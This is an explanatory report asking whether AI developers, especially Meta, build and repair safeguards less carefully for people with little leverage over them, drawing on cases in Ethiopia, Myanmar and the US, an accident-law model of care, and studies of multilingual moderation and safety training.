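# Are AI systems built and checked less carefully when their errors fall on people with no leverage over the developer?

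## Who does an AI developer answer to, and who bears the errors?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems decide how much to spend on making them safe, including how many languages to test in, how many reviewers to hire, and how soon to fix a reported fault. Some of the people affected by the systems' mistakes pay the company, vote in the country where it has its headquarters, or can take it to court, while others have no leverage over it. Developers may take less care over the people without leverage. A more innocent explanation for any difference in safety is that safety may be harder to achieve for some groups, because there is less data about them or fewer customers among them to cover the cost.

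Two complaints against Meta, which owns Facebook, illustrate what leverage over a developer means. In August 2024 Robby Starbuck, a conservative American activist, discovered that Meta's chatbot was producing false statements about him, including that he had joined the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He contacted Meta's executives and lawyers. His later complaint alleges that the falsehoods continued for months and that Meta then "fixed" the problem by wiping his name from the chatbot's written answers (Parvini, 2025, *Robby Starbuck files defamation lawsuit against Meta*). In April 2025 he sued for more than $5 million and posted a video about it. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, publicly apologised to him. By August the two sides had settled, and Starbuck was advising Meta on political bias in its AI (Duffy, *Right-wing activist Robby Starbuck joins Meta as an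 AI advisor*).

Abrham Meareg's complaint concerned his father, Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor in the Ethiopian city of Bahir Dar. In autumn 2021, during the war in the Tigray region, Facebook posts gave the professor's name, photograph and workplace and linked him to the Tigrayan side. Abrham repeatedly reported the posts through Facebook's reporting function, according to Amnesty International's *A Death Sentence for My Father* (2023). On 3 November, a group of men followed the professor home and shot him dead. Abrham told The World (2022) that Facebook notified him a week later that one of the posts broke its rules and would be removed, but that one post was still online more than a year after the killing. In December 2022, he and two others petitioned Kenya's High Court. Almost four years later, the court was still handling preliminary matters. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court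 Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) previews a hearing set for 12 November 2026 on whether the petitioners may add new evidence. Meta told Amnesty that it disagreed with the organisation's findings and would not comment further during the litigation.

Two cases can't establish a pattern, and these two differ in more than the complainants' standing. Defamation is a much older and more familiar claim than one that holds a company responsible for how its software ranks other people's posts. Complaining also failed for both men, in Starbuck's case for months. His position changed because of a lawsuit in an American court, along with an audience and a political climate that Meta had reasons to care about.

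### The developer's constituency

In this report, a developer's *constituency* is the people whose reactions can help or hurt it: paying customers, investors, voters and regulators in its home country, and anyone able to sue it. *Leverage* is the ability to make the developer suffer consequences for a failure. People can belong to the constituency to different degrees, and the same person can have leverage in some respects but not others.

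Leverage is cruder than accountability, because people can have it without any right to it. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) defines accountability as a relationship in which some actors have the *right* to hold others to standards, judge their conduct and impose sanctions. It describes two views of who has that right. On the "participation" view, it belongs to the people a decision affects, and on the "delegation" view, it belongs to those who gave the decision-maker power. World Bank officials, for example, see themselves as answering to the states that empowered them, while critics call the Bank unaccountable because it doesn't answer to the poor people its policies affect. Both descriptions can be true at once. A company can also answer fully to its shareholders while a family in Bahir Dar has no way to hold it to account. Starbuck's following,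 by contrast, gave him influence over Meta that he had no right to under either view.

Grant and Keohane also point out that although accountability operates after the fact, people who expect a sanction may behave better to avoid it. A developer could therefore take more care before anything goes wrong if the people its errors would affect have leverage over it.

Leverage runs through five main channels, and each of them can be closed.

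Paying customers have leverage over a developer because they can cancel. Facebook's users pay nothing, so their leverage is the attention that Meta sells to advertisers, and they can withdraw it only if they have somewhere else to go. Many people in Ethiopia didn't. Gathimba quotes the Oversight Board, the Meta-funded body that reviews the company's moderation decisions, which noted in December 2021 that Ethiopian media carried little or no coverage of the conflict areas and that people relied on Facebook for it. Leaving wouldn't have helped the professor anyway, because closing an account does not take down what other people have posted about its owner.

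*Complaint.* A complaint has to reach someone who can read both it and the post or answer it concerns. Just Security observed that Facebook often did not translate its help and rules pages into local languages. Several people whom Amnesty International (2023) interviewed about Ethiopia had concluded that reporting posts was pointless. Users in the European Union can also take a dispute to an outside body under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, but this option has limits. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, reports in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that in the vast majority of disputes over suspended accounts, platforms are unable or unwilling to hand over the content a reviewer would need to see. It has also complained, according to MLex's *Most content-moderation decisions were overturned by EU appeals body, report finds* (2025), that platforms do too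 little to tell users the option exists.

Bad press hurts a developer if its customers, investors or politicians read it. The Guardian (2021) concluded from internal documents that Facebook had dealt first with political manipulation that drew media attention or affected wealthy countries, and had let major abuses continue in poor, small and non-western ones. Facebook rejected this. In a statement published by Canal Meio, its spokesperson said the company went after abuse around the world and had taken down more than 100 networks, many of them outside the West. Both accounts could be accurate, since the number of takedowns is weak evidence of which cases staff handled first.

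*Vote and regulator.* Ethiopians do not elect the US Congress. They have their own government, but a government may not want to press the developer, or may be part of the problem. Amnesty found that Ethiopia's prime minister had posted on Facebook calling Tigrayan forces "weeds" and a "cancer". In an opinion piece, Gathimba argues that Kenya's government has in effect sided with Meta because it wants outsourcing jobs.

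In August 2026, officials in Meta's home country obtained a settlement over harm to children. Twenty-nine US states had taken the company to trial, and the settlement eventually covered 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia, according to the Irish Examiner's *Meta reaches €14.3 billion settlement over social media harms to children* (2026). If the court approves it, Meta will be committed to default daily limits, overnight restrictions and stronger age checks for teenagers in the US. Jahangir (2026), in *What Meta's US Settlement on Child Safety Means for Europe*, notes that regulators in Europe, Australia, Brazil and elsewhere had spent years pursuing similar measures. She quotes Owen Bennett, a British policy expert and an outsider to Meta, who thinks pressure from American courts and politicians affects an American company differently. Foreign regulators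 do have some power, and many already have laws that oblige platforms to assess risks to the young.

To take a developer to court, a claimant needs money, time, a claim that the law recognises and a court with power over the company. Meta argued that it could not be sued in Kenya because it isn't registered there and Facebook's terms of service send disputes to American courts. In April 2025 a judge ruled that the case could proceed (Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2025). Gathimba explains that the judge did so because Facebook's posts were going through a content review centre in Nairobi when the petition was filed. The contractor that ran the centre stopped the work three months after that. Meta's critics had wanted it to place reviewers in the region, but the ruling seems to give companies a reason not to, since the reviewers' presence allowed people there to sue Meta in a local court.

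### Deciding, benefiting and being exposed

Constituency describes the developer's side, and a scheme from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson helps describe the other. His *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (2018) sorts the people a risk concerns into those who decide on it, those who benefit from it and those who are exposed to it. One person can hold two or all three of these roles.

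An engineer who writes a spam filter for her own mailbox decides how strict to make it, benefits from the tidy inbox, and bears the loss if it blocks a job offer. Nobody needs to force her to be careful. When other people build the product, the people who make the decisions, get the benefits and bear the errors usually overlap only partly. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) gives the example of a passenger in a self-driving car, who is exposed to the risk of a crash and also benefits from the ride. She decides whether to get in, but not how the car behaves at a junction. A pedestrian who is crossing the road there makes neither decision.

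In a police search by face recognition, different people can build the system, use it and bear its errors. A police force buys software that compares a suspect's photograph with a large collection of stored ones. The developer decides how to build and test it, and the police decide when to search and what to do with the result. The developer is paid and the police get leads, while the people at risk are those who look like the suspect, who may never have heard of the product. They may benefit a little from living in a city where the police solve more crimes, but so do residents who don't look like a suspect. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of experts, calls such people "affected stakeholders", a category of members of the public, consumers and employees who are subject to AI decisions and need not be users of the system. Similarly, a *risk-bearer* is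 anyone who suffers the harm if the system fails, whether or not they use it.

*Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (2025), which applies Hansson's method to a blockchain technology, singles out two combinations as troubling. In one, people decide and benefit without matching exposure to the risk, which encourages risk-taking and dilutes accountability. In the other, people are exposed to the risk but neither benefit nor decide. Whether exposure entitles someone to a say is an ethical question, but people without a say can still have leverage. Starbuck learned of the chatbot's claims from a screenshot that a motorcycle dealership had posted to attack him. He was exposed to the risk from those answers, didn't benefit from them and had no part in decisions about them, but he still made Meta respond.

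### Three kinds of safety quality gap

A *safeguard* is any training, filter, test or human review meant to prevent a harmful output or decision. A *safety quality gap* is a difference in how well safeguards serve different groups, and it can take three forms.

A gap in *results* is a difference in error rates, for example if the filter misses more threats in one language than in another. A gap in *effort* is a difference in what the developer put in, such as money, staff, and tests before release. A gap in *repair* is a difference in how long a fault remains after the developer learns of it. In Abrham's case, that period began with his first report.

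Gaps in results are the easiest for outsiders to measure, but they don't by themselves show that anyone took less care. Suppose a developer spends twice as much per user on language B as on language A, and its system still makes more mistakes in B because B has several dialects and hardly any text to learn from. If the developer took less care with either language, it was A. Equal error rates may also hide unequal effort if one group's task is easier.

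Evidence about effort bears more directly on the question of care, but it requires deciding what to count. Equal spending per language, per user and per expected injury are three different standards, and a developer could meet one while falling far short of the others. A small market is also an ambiguous excuse for spending little on a group, because low revenue both makes fixed costs harder to recover and gives customers little leverage over the developer.

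Slow repair looks like stronger evidence of carelessness, because the developer already knows about the fault. But some faults are hard to fix. James Grimmelmann, a law professor whom Parvini quotes on the Starbuck case, calls preventing a chatbot from inventing falsehoods "an honestly difficult problem". Deleting a post is technically trivial by comparison, but it requires someone who can read and judge the post in time, which depends on how much effort the company makes. The most informative comparison would be between groups with similar data and equally hard tasks but different leverage, and such groups are hard to find.

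### Classifiers, thresholds and safety training

Many of the systems in dispute are *classifiers*, programs that sort items into categories. A developer trains a classifier on examples that people have labelled, such as posts marked "hate speech" or "acceptable", and the program then scores each new item. Facebook's hate-speech detector works this way, and International Crisis Group calls the company's human moderators the second line of defence.

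A classifier produces a *false positive* when it flags something harmless and a *false negative* when it misses something harmful. In content moderation, these errors are called *over-enforcement*, removing posts that break no rule, and *under-enforcement*, leaving up posts that break one. In face recognition, a false positive is a match between photographs of two different people.

The *threshold* is the score above which the system acts. Here is an invented example with 1,000 posts, of which 50 break the rules:

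| Threshold | Rule-breaking posts removed (of 50) | Rule-breaking posts missed | Harmless posts removed (of 950) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 5 | 95 |

Lowering the threshold removes 15 more hateful posts, sparing 15 potential victims if each post has one, but it also removes 85 more harmless posts. This shifts errors from one group of people to another without improving the classifier. Better training data or a better design can reduce both kinds of error at once, but that costs money, while moving a threshold costs almost nothing. Using the same threshold for everyone also doesn't guarantee equal treatment. If the classifier tends to give higher scores to harmless posts in one dialect, speakers of that dialect will lose more posts. The person who sets the threshold may not be affected by either kind of error.

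*Language models*, the systems behind chatbots, first learn to predict text from enormous quantities of it, some of it vile or dangerous. Developers then add *safety training*. They show the model examples of good and bad responses, or reward it for responses that raters prefer, until it tends to refuse requests for help making a bomb and to answer questions about fireworks safety. The same two errors are possible here, as the model can help with something harmful or refuse something harmless. Because the training examples are in particular languages, it is an open question in each case how far the training carries over to a language with few examples.

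A *low-resource language* is one with little digital text and few labelled datasets, however many people speak it. Amharic and Oromo, the most widely used languages in Ethiopia, have tens of millions of speakers but far less text online than many European languages with fewer speakers. Developers can't fix all of this shortage, because nobody can commission decades of newspapers and web pages. But a developer that lacks labelled examples in Amharic can pay Amharic speakers to write them.

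## Why would a developer take less care over people who cannot push back?

Paying Amharic speakers to label posts costs money, as does every other safeguard. A company that considers only its own finances will pay for a safeguard if it saves the company more than it costs. The safeguard may spare the people it protects far larger losses, but the company will count those losses only if they would have cost the company money too.

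### The standard model of care

Economists who study accident law have analysed this kind of choice since the 1970s. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) surveys the work and credits its first central results to a 1973 paper by Brown. In the basic version, someone whose activity may injure others chooses how much care to take. More care costs more but makes an accident less likely. The best level for society minimises the cost of care plus the *expected harm*, which is the probability of an accident multiplied by the damage it would do. An injurer who always pays for the damage will choose that level out of self-interest.

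Injurers don't always pay for the harm they cause. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) accounts for this by calculating an injurer's expected payment as the damages, capped at what the injurer owns, multiplied by the chance of a lawsuit. Victims may never sue when harm is hard to trace to its source or when each of many people is harmed only a little, and injurers who expect this take too little care.

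Lawsuits are only one way for harm to come back to an AI developer. A wider version of the model puts all of them into one number, λ (lambda), the share of the harm that returns to the developer. The developer then chooses a level of care x to minimise

c(x) + λ · p(x) · H

where c(x) is the cost of the care, p(x) is the probability of a failure given that care, and H is the harm a failure would do. If a failure does $1 million of damage and costs the developer $250,000 in cancelled subscriptions, fines and legal bills, λ is 0.25.

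In an invented example, each unit of care costs $1 million. Expected harm starts at $10 million, and each unit of care halves the harm that remains.

| Units of care | Expected harm left ($m) | Saving to developer from the latest unit, λ = 1 ($m) | Same, λ = 0.25 ($m) | Same, λ = 0.1 ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | – | – | – |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
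| 4 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

The developer keeps buying care as long as the next unit saves it more than $1 million. With λ = 1 it buys three units, and $1.25 million of expected harm remains. With λ = 0.25 it buys one, leaving $5 million, and with λ = 0.1 it buys none. As λ falls, the total cost to everyone, care plus harm, rises from $4.25 million to $6 million to $10 million, while the developer's own cost drops from $4.25 million to $2.25 million to $1 million. This can happen without anyone at the company disliking the neglected group, or even thinking about it.

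A smaller group might have full leverage, λ = 1, but only $1.5 million of expected harm. The first unit of care would prevent $0.75 million of harm and cost $1 million, so the developer buys none. From outside, this group's treatment looks the same as that of a group with no leverage. The developer would also treat a group with $10 million of expected harm and λ = 0.15 the same way, because the decision depends only on the product of λ and the expected harm.

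The two cases do differ for society, since care for the smaller group would cost more than the harm it prevented. That may be little comfort to the people in that group. If the $10 million in expected harm is spread over a million people and the $1.5 million over 150,000, each person in either group faces the same expected loss of $10, but only the larger group is worth protecting by this arithmetic. Much of the care that AI systems need costs about the same however many people it protects. For example, building and testing a filter for a language costs about as much for 100,000 speakers as for 100 million.

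### What λ depends on

Even a serious and easily preventable harm can have a λ of zero. Shavell gives an example in which an injury costs the victim 100 and a lawsuit would cost 200. The injurer could cut the chance of injury from 100% to 1% by spending 1 on care. But no victim will spend 200 to recover 100, so the injurer takes no care and the loss is 100. If victims were sure to sue, the injurer would take care, and the total expected cost, including litigation, would be 4. Everyone at risk would benefit from the threat of a suit, but no single victim would gain by bringing one.

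Paying customers can also discipline a firm through what they buy, if they know enough about its product's risks. In Shavell's analysis, customers who can see how risky each firm's product is will add their expected losses to the price and buy whatever is cheapest overall. Firms then take the right amount of care even without liability law. If customers know only the average risk across the industry, a firm can't charge more for being safer, and without liability it takes no care. A Hausa speaker who subscribes to a chatbot is probably closer to this second case, because there are few published tests of how well safeguards work in Hausa. In either case, buying decisions don't protect people who bear the risk but aren't customers, such as a pedestrian or a man who looks like a suspect.

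A low λ also affects where a developer launches a product. Suppose entering a new market is worth $2 million to the developer and carries the $10 million risk from the example. With λ = 1, the cheapest combination of care and harm costs the developer $4.25 million, so it stays out. With λ = 0.1, it enters, takes no care and bears $1 million of the risk. More leverage could therefore leave people with no service instead of a safer one, which would be a loss if the service was useful to them.

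### Shared safeguards

So far the developer has bought care separately for each group. But many safeguards protect everyone who uses a system, so care taken because some users have leverage also protects those who don't. Suppose one group has λ = 1, another has λ = 0.1, each has $10 million at stake, and every unit of care covers both. Without any care, $11 million of harm would return to the developer. The developer therefore buys three units, which leaves each group with $1.25 million of expected harm. If it had bought care separately, it would have bought none for the weaker group.

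This *spillover* means that groups can be equally safe even when the developer is completely indifferent to one of them. Gaps should appear where care has to be provided separately for each group, as with reviewers who read Oromo, labelled examples of local slurs, and tests in a particular language. Starbuck alleges that Meta removed his name from the chatbot's answers, a repair specific to him that would have done nothing for the next person the chatbot defamed.

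Safety work on a language model in one language partly carries over to others. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, reviewed 50 studies and concluded that safety training in well-resourced languages often works less well in other languages. Some methods carry over better. One filter, trained on nine languages including Hindi and Thai, also worked in languages outside its training data. In another study, researchers machine-translated posts into English and ran an English classifier on them, which beat multilingual classifiers in most low-resource languages. A developer using this approach can reuse its English safety work, but it needs a decent translation system first. Teaching a model a new language can also weaken its existing safeguards, even if all the new text is harmless.

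### Other explanations for the same gap

In the model, a developer buys the first unit of care only if

λ × H × r > k

where H is now the expected harm before any care, r is the share of it that the unit removes, and k is the unit's price. In the example r was one half and k was $1 million. Leverage is only one of the four terms, and each of the rival explanations works through one of the others.

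*Fixed costs* make k large compared with what a small group has at stake. If they were the main reason for neglect, developers' attention to a language should roughly follow its number of speakers. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) checked this by counting the AI models for each language on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. Among languages with at least one model, speaker numbers explained only about 30% of the variation. Breton, with some 200,000 speakers, had as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million. Nigerian Pidgin had ten models for roughly 85 million speakers.

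However, speakers differ in wealth, and a company cares more about revenue than about the number of speakers. *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* (Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig, 2021) found that the economic output of a language's users predicted the number of research papers on it much better than the number of users did, although the two measures overlap heavily. This finding fits equally well whether a language gets less attention because its market is small or because its speakers have little leverage. Both studies measure general effort, often by academics or volunteers, rather than how much companies spend on safeguards.

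*Scarce data* lowers r, because a unit of spending achieves less when the system has learned little of the language. If each unit of care removes only 5% of the harm, even a group with λ = 1 and $10 million at stake gets no care, since the first unit would save $0.5 million, less than it costs. Several of the studies that Lemofouet and colleagues reviewed identify scarce data as the main obstacle for language models, because safety training works poorly in languages that were rare in the model's initial training text.

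But careful work can partly make up for a shortage of data. In one study of Hindi, 40,000 translated training examples, filtered for quality, did at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. Social conditions also predict where developers put their effort. Occhini and colleagues found that existing language resources and social conditions, such as education and internet use, each independently predicted the number of models. They also identified 597 languages, mostly in Africa and Asia, that had fewer than three models or other language technologies despite having the foundations to support more.

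A *harder task* would lower r too, even with plenty of data. Turkish, for example, builds long words from many small parts, so each word form is rare, and language models tend to do worse on languages of this type. Arnett and Bergen (2024), in *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, tested whether the grammar was responsible. They first compared 1,989 small models in 252 languages, matched for the number of word fragments in their training text, and the gap remained. But some languages and scripts need more bytes to express the same content, so datasets that look equal may not hold equal amounts of information. Correcting for this narrowed the gap more than anything else they tried, and they concluded that no language is inherently harder for a model to learn because of how it forms words. However, they measured how well a model predicts text, and judging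 whether a post is a threat may still be harder in one place than another, for instance if it depends on knowing about a local feud or a slur that outsiders don't recognise.

*Ignorance of the fault* makes the developer underestimate H. If it believes that $1.5 million is at stake when the true figure is $10 million, it takes no care even with λ = 1. Such ignorance is plausible for many languages, since Lemofouet and colleagues found far fewer safety tests for African languages than for those of other multilingual regions. Of the rival explanations, this one is the least independent of leverage, because finding faults costs money and a developer has little reason to pay to find faults that harm people who can't hurt it.

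### Telling the explanations apart

Researchers studying pollution have also had to separate rival explanations for an unequal outcome. Hamilton (1995), in *Testing for environmental racism*, looked at where American hazardous-waste companies planned to expand between 1987 and 1992. The neighbourhoods they targeted were on average 25% non-white, compared with 18% elsewhere. Prejudice could explain that difference, but so could differences in residents' ability to pay for a cleaner environment or in their readiness to organise against a polluter. Hamilton tested the three explanations against each other, since each implies that companies would choose different neighbourhoods.

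The explanations for unequal safeguards also have different implications:

| Explanation | Who should fare worst | Leverage rises, task stays the same | Developer learns of a fault | Developer makes equal effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little leverage | Groups that can't hurt the developer, even with ample data | Gap shrinks | Even cheap repairs wait | Results become similar |
| Fixed costs | Small groups, powerful or not | Little change, unless the pressure exceeds the harm | Repairs wait if the group is small | Results become similar |
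| Scarce data | Languages with little text | More spending, modest improvement | Repair is slow despite spending | Gap remains |
| Harder task | Groups whose cases are difficult to judge | More spending, modest improvement | Repair is slow despite spending | Gap remains, even with matched data |
| Ignorance | Groups nobody tests | Little change, unless complaints reveal the fault | Repair is quick | Results become similar |

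American military hospitals provided a nearly ideal comparison, because patients' leverage differed while the task stayed the same. Active-duty patients treated there can't sue for negligent care, but family members treated in the same hospitals can. When a base hospital closed, service members who moved to civilian hospitals gained the right to sue, which their families already had. In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) used these differences to estimate that immunity from lawsuits reduced inpatient spending by 5%. They call the evidence suggestive and found no measurable harm to patients.

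This result supports the idea that leverage increases effort, but it weakens the idea that more effort improves safety. The extra 5% may have been care that doctors ordered to protect themselves, like a fourth unit in the invented example. An AI developer that spends less on a group may also be cutting waste, so evidence about spending needs to come with evidence about errors. The patients who could not sue also had some leverage, because the military needs its personnel to be healthy.

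Few settings let some patients sue and deny that right to similar ones, as NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* points out, so comparisons this clean are rare. A similar comparison might be possible for social media. French speakers in France have rights under the Digital Services Act that French speakers in Senegal lack, so a researcher could compare how fast a platform answers reports from each group. Comparing the automatic filter's error rates would be less useful because both countries may share the same filter. Improvements made for users in France would then also reach users in Senegal and hide any difference in care.

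Even if pressure shrinks a gap in care, a lack of pressure may not have caused it. In the invented example, the small group with $1.5 million at stake gets no care when a failure costs the developer as much as it costs the victims (λ = 1). If publicity or political influence makes the failure cost the developer twice as much as the victims (λ = 2), the group gets one unit of care. Starbuck may have been in this position, since Meta had more to fear from him than paying for the damage to his reputation.

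A developer's response to a known fault is another way to test whether ignorance caused it. If so, the developer should fix the fault quickly once told, as some face-analysis companies did after researchers named them and published their error rates. A fault that persists may just be hard to fix, so the most informative cases are faults that are easy to fix. British police, for example, raised the match threshold for their face searches to reduce unequal errors and then reversed the change, which a shortage of data can't explain.

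Researchers can also equalise effort and see whether the results become equal. In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) trained an older open model on the same safety examples translated into ten languages. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 77.4% to 57.4% in the high-resource languages, but only from 80.4% to 70.6% in the low-resource ones. This is evidence that scarce data contributes to the gap, and that developers could not close it just by repeating their English safety training in other languages. But the effort was equal only at the last stage, and a fair test would have to count it from the beginning. The model had already been trained on far more text in some languages than in others, partly because of what its developer chose to collect, and machine translation probably produced worse safety examples in Igbo than in French.

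### Motives outside the model

Developers employ people who care about more than the company's costs, and this can protect groups with no leverage. In the military hospitals, spending on patients who couldn't sue was only 5% lower. Professional norms are a likely reason, and so are hospital routines that don't distinguish between patients. Similarly, an engineer who thinks it shoddy to release an untested filter may insist on testing it in Amharic even if nobody in Ethiopia can complain.

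A developer's concern for its reputation may depend on whether the people it harms have leverage. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied the share prices of British financial firms after regulators announced fines. When the misconduct had hurt customers or investors, the firms lost nearly nine times the fine in market value through damage to their reputations. They suffered no such loss when it had hurt third parties. In a 2011 version of the paper, Armour and colleagues reported that fines for harming third parties had, if anything, a weakly positive effect on share prices. An AI company whose product contributes to a killing abroad may face more outrage than these firms did, but the outrage won't cost it much unless it reaches people who trade with the company.

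A public mission can direct effort to small groups that no market would serve. Occhini and colleagues attribute the unusually high number of models for Finnish and several Saami languages to the European Union's support for minority languages. Speakers of those languages also vote in wealthy democracies, so it is hard to tell how much of the effort came from the mission and how much from their leverage. Companies have also pledged to leave no language behind, but the number of languages covered is a poor measure of whether they kept that promise, because a single model can list hundreds of languages and serve many of them badly.

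Developers sometimes choose which languages to work on for reasons other than the speakers' need or leverage. Latin and Ancient Greek have more models than their speaker numbers would predict because they have academic prestige and plenty of copyright-free text. In May 2013, Microsoft released a translation system for Klingon, a language invented for *Star Trek*, when Somali and Igbo had none.

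## Are posts moderated less carefully in languages other than English?

Moderation is a good place to look for neglect of people without leverage, because a reviewer or a classifier often protects speakers of only one language. Outsiders know more about moderation at Facebook than at any other company, because Frances Haugen, a product manager, left Facebook in 2021 with copies of thousands of pages of internal documents.

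### How Facebook divided its effort

One of Haugen's documents shows that Facebook allotted 87% of the time it budgeted for classifying misinformation to the United States and 13% to the rest of the world, although North Americans made up only about 10% of daily users, according to TIME's *The 5 Most Important Revelations From the ‘Facebook Papers’* (2021). If all North American users are counted as being in the US, Facebook budgeted about 60 times as much time per user there as elsewhere.

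The 87% of the budget probably went to the United States, though some accounts, including Haugen's testimony to the US Senate, say it went to English. TIME describes a split between one country and all the others, and compares it with a share of users that is also counted by place. If so, the 87% covered Spanish speakers in Texas but not English speakers in Lagos. Haugen also told British lawmakers that she would be "unsurprised" if safety systems built mainly for American English under-enforced in the UK.

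Market size doesn't explain a split this lopsided. India had 340 million Facebook users, more than any other country, but the company lacked the resources and expertise to deal with abuse in India's 22 official languages. Lien and Vishwanath write in *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* (2025) that its moderation algorithm supported four of them in 2019. Advertisers pay far less to reach an Indian than an American, so revenue is a fairer measure of market size than the number of users. But according to the company's accounts, a little under half of its 2021 revenue came from the US and Canada, well short of 87%.

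There are good reasons not to rely much on this figure alone. It covers time spent on one task, and Facebook may have divided its spending on hate speech or outside contractors quite differently. The 2020 presidential election probably drew extra attention to American misinformation. The extra time also didn't guarantee good results. Employees repeatedly warned about false claims of election fraud in 2020, and according to TIME, the company's leaders did little about them.

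Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told investors in October 2021 that hate speech was harder to detect than some other content because the company operated in around 150 languages, with a lot of cultural nuance. The harder task must also be part of the reason for weak results. But in 2020 Facebook had no classifier at all for misinformation in Burmese, or for hate speech in Oromo or Amharic. Difficulty explains the lack of a classifier only if the company expected the results to be too poor to justify the cost.

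Some omissions had little to do with difficulty. In Afghanistan, Pashto speakers who wanted to report a post had to choose from categories that Facebook had not translated into Pashto. A translator can do a short menu in a day, without any training data, and for so little money that fixed costs can hardly explain the omission.

### Myanmar and Ethiopia

From August 2017, Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, members of a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. Dehumanising posts about them had circulated on Facebook for years. Reuters reported in 2018 that the company had only two reviewers who could read Burmese in early 2015, and that researchers and activists had long warned it about such posts.

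A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in 2018 that Facebook had been a useful tool for people spreading hatred and that the company's response had been slow and ineffective. The mission called for an independent investigation of how far the posts had led to violence. Facebook commissioned an assessment from BSR, a consultancy, and when it published the result that November it conceded that it had not done enough to stop people from using the platform to incite violence. The neglect is therefore well documented, since the company accepts it. Nobody has established how much of the violence would have happened anyway, and the army had persecuted the Rohingya long before Facebook reached Myanmar.

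Facebook's response to the scandal is better evidence of how much care it took than the scandal itself. When a US senator pressed Zuckerberg about Myanmar at a hearing in Washington in April 2018, he promised to hire dozens more Burmese-speaking reviewers. By November the company had about 100. Burmese had not become easier to moderate, and the company had already known about the problem, so neither difficulty nor ignorance explains why it had waited. It hired the reviewers once American politicians, the UN and the international press were asking about them, as one would expect if the Burmese themselves had too little leverage. Facebook could also have acted out of horror at the news. The fix was incomplete, since the company still had no classifier for Burmese misinformation two years later.

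Haugen thought this was typical. She told the British lawmakers that Facebook's strategy was to wait until "the crisis has begun" and then slow down harmful content with emergency measures, instead of making the platform safer beforehand. A company that considers only its own interests might well behave like this, because the attention a crisis brings makes further failures more damaging to the company.

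In Ethiopia, too, the evidence of neglect is stronger than the evidence of its effects. Facebook had no Oromo or Amharic classifiers in 2020, the year the war in Tigray began, but it may have built one by autumn 2021, when the posts about Meareg Amare appeared. His son's reports are better evidence of neglect, because they alerted Facebook to the posts directly. No one has proven that the killers acted because of the posts, or that removing them promptly would have saved the professor.

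### Arabic speakers got both kinds of error

Neglect can also lead a company to remove too much. Facebook banned a hashtag about the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem because its algorithm confused the mosque with the Al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigade, an armed group. It later apologised. According to an internal document cited by Lien and Vishwanath, the algorithms that looked for terrorist content in Arabic misclassified posts 77% of the time in the Middle East and North Africa. Facebook's moderation once flagged an Egyptian broadcaster's criticism of a cleric as promoting terrorism.

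While the company was removing harmless Arabic posts, it was also missing much of the hate speech in Arabic. In 2020 its classifiers detected 40% of hateful Arabic content on Facebook and only 6% on Instagram, according to an internal document that High cites in *Facebook’s Search Interventions* (2025).

Arabic has many dialects, and a classifier that has learned too little of them will both miss harmful posts and flag harmless ones. Leverage might still affect which mistakes a company tolerates. If Facebook misses a terrorist video, it may have to answer to governments in Washington and Brussels, but if it wrongly deletes an Egyptian broadcaster's post, it faces few consequences. It therefore has a reason to set a low threshold for flagging terrorism and accept the false positives. It has less to fear from either error when moderating hate speech among Arabic speakers, so it has less reason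 to build a good classifier at all. This explanation is inferred from the pattern of errors, which poor handling of dialects could produce on its own.

### Two tests from outside the company

Most of the internal figures date from around 2020. Two studies from February 2025 used simpler methods that outsiders could apply themselves.

When someone searches Facebook for certain words related to suicide, drugs or sex, the site shows a warning or an offer of help. High tested whether this safeguard works as well in Spanish as in English. She chose 57 English words on topics that the company's rules restrict, and paired each with a direct Spanish equivalent after consulting language teachers at Harvard. She opened two new accounts with the same name and birth date, set one to English and the other to Spanish, and searched for the words from the US.

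| Topic of the words | Pairs | English words that triggered a message | Spanish words that triggered a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| All topics | 57 | 28 (49.1%) | 12 (21.1%) |
| Drugs and other restricted goods | 17 | 11 | 4 |
| Suicide, self-injury and eating disorders | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Violence and incitement | 10 | 2 | 1 |

If the two languages had the same underlying rate, a difference as large as the overall one would arise by chance less than once in 500 tests (p = 0.0017). For example, "kill" triggered an offer of help, but the Spanish equivalent, "matar", didn't. One of the four Spanish drug words that triggered an offer was "crack", which is also an English word.

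High ran this small test alone, with one account per language, and chose the words herself, so the percentages describe her list and not Spanish searches in general. She also ran it before Meta changed its moderation policies in January 2025. Still, scarce data is a poor explanation for the gap, because Spanish has hundreds of millions of speakers and a vast amount of digital text. The gap also looks cheap to fix, although the fix may involve more than translating a list. High doubts that Facebook uses a simple list of banned words, because some terms she copied directly from its published rules triggered nothing even in English.

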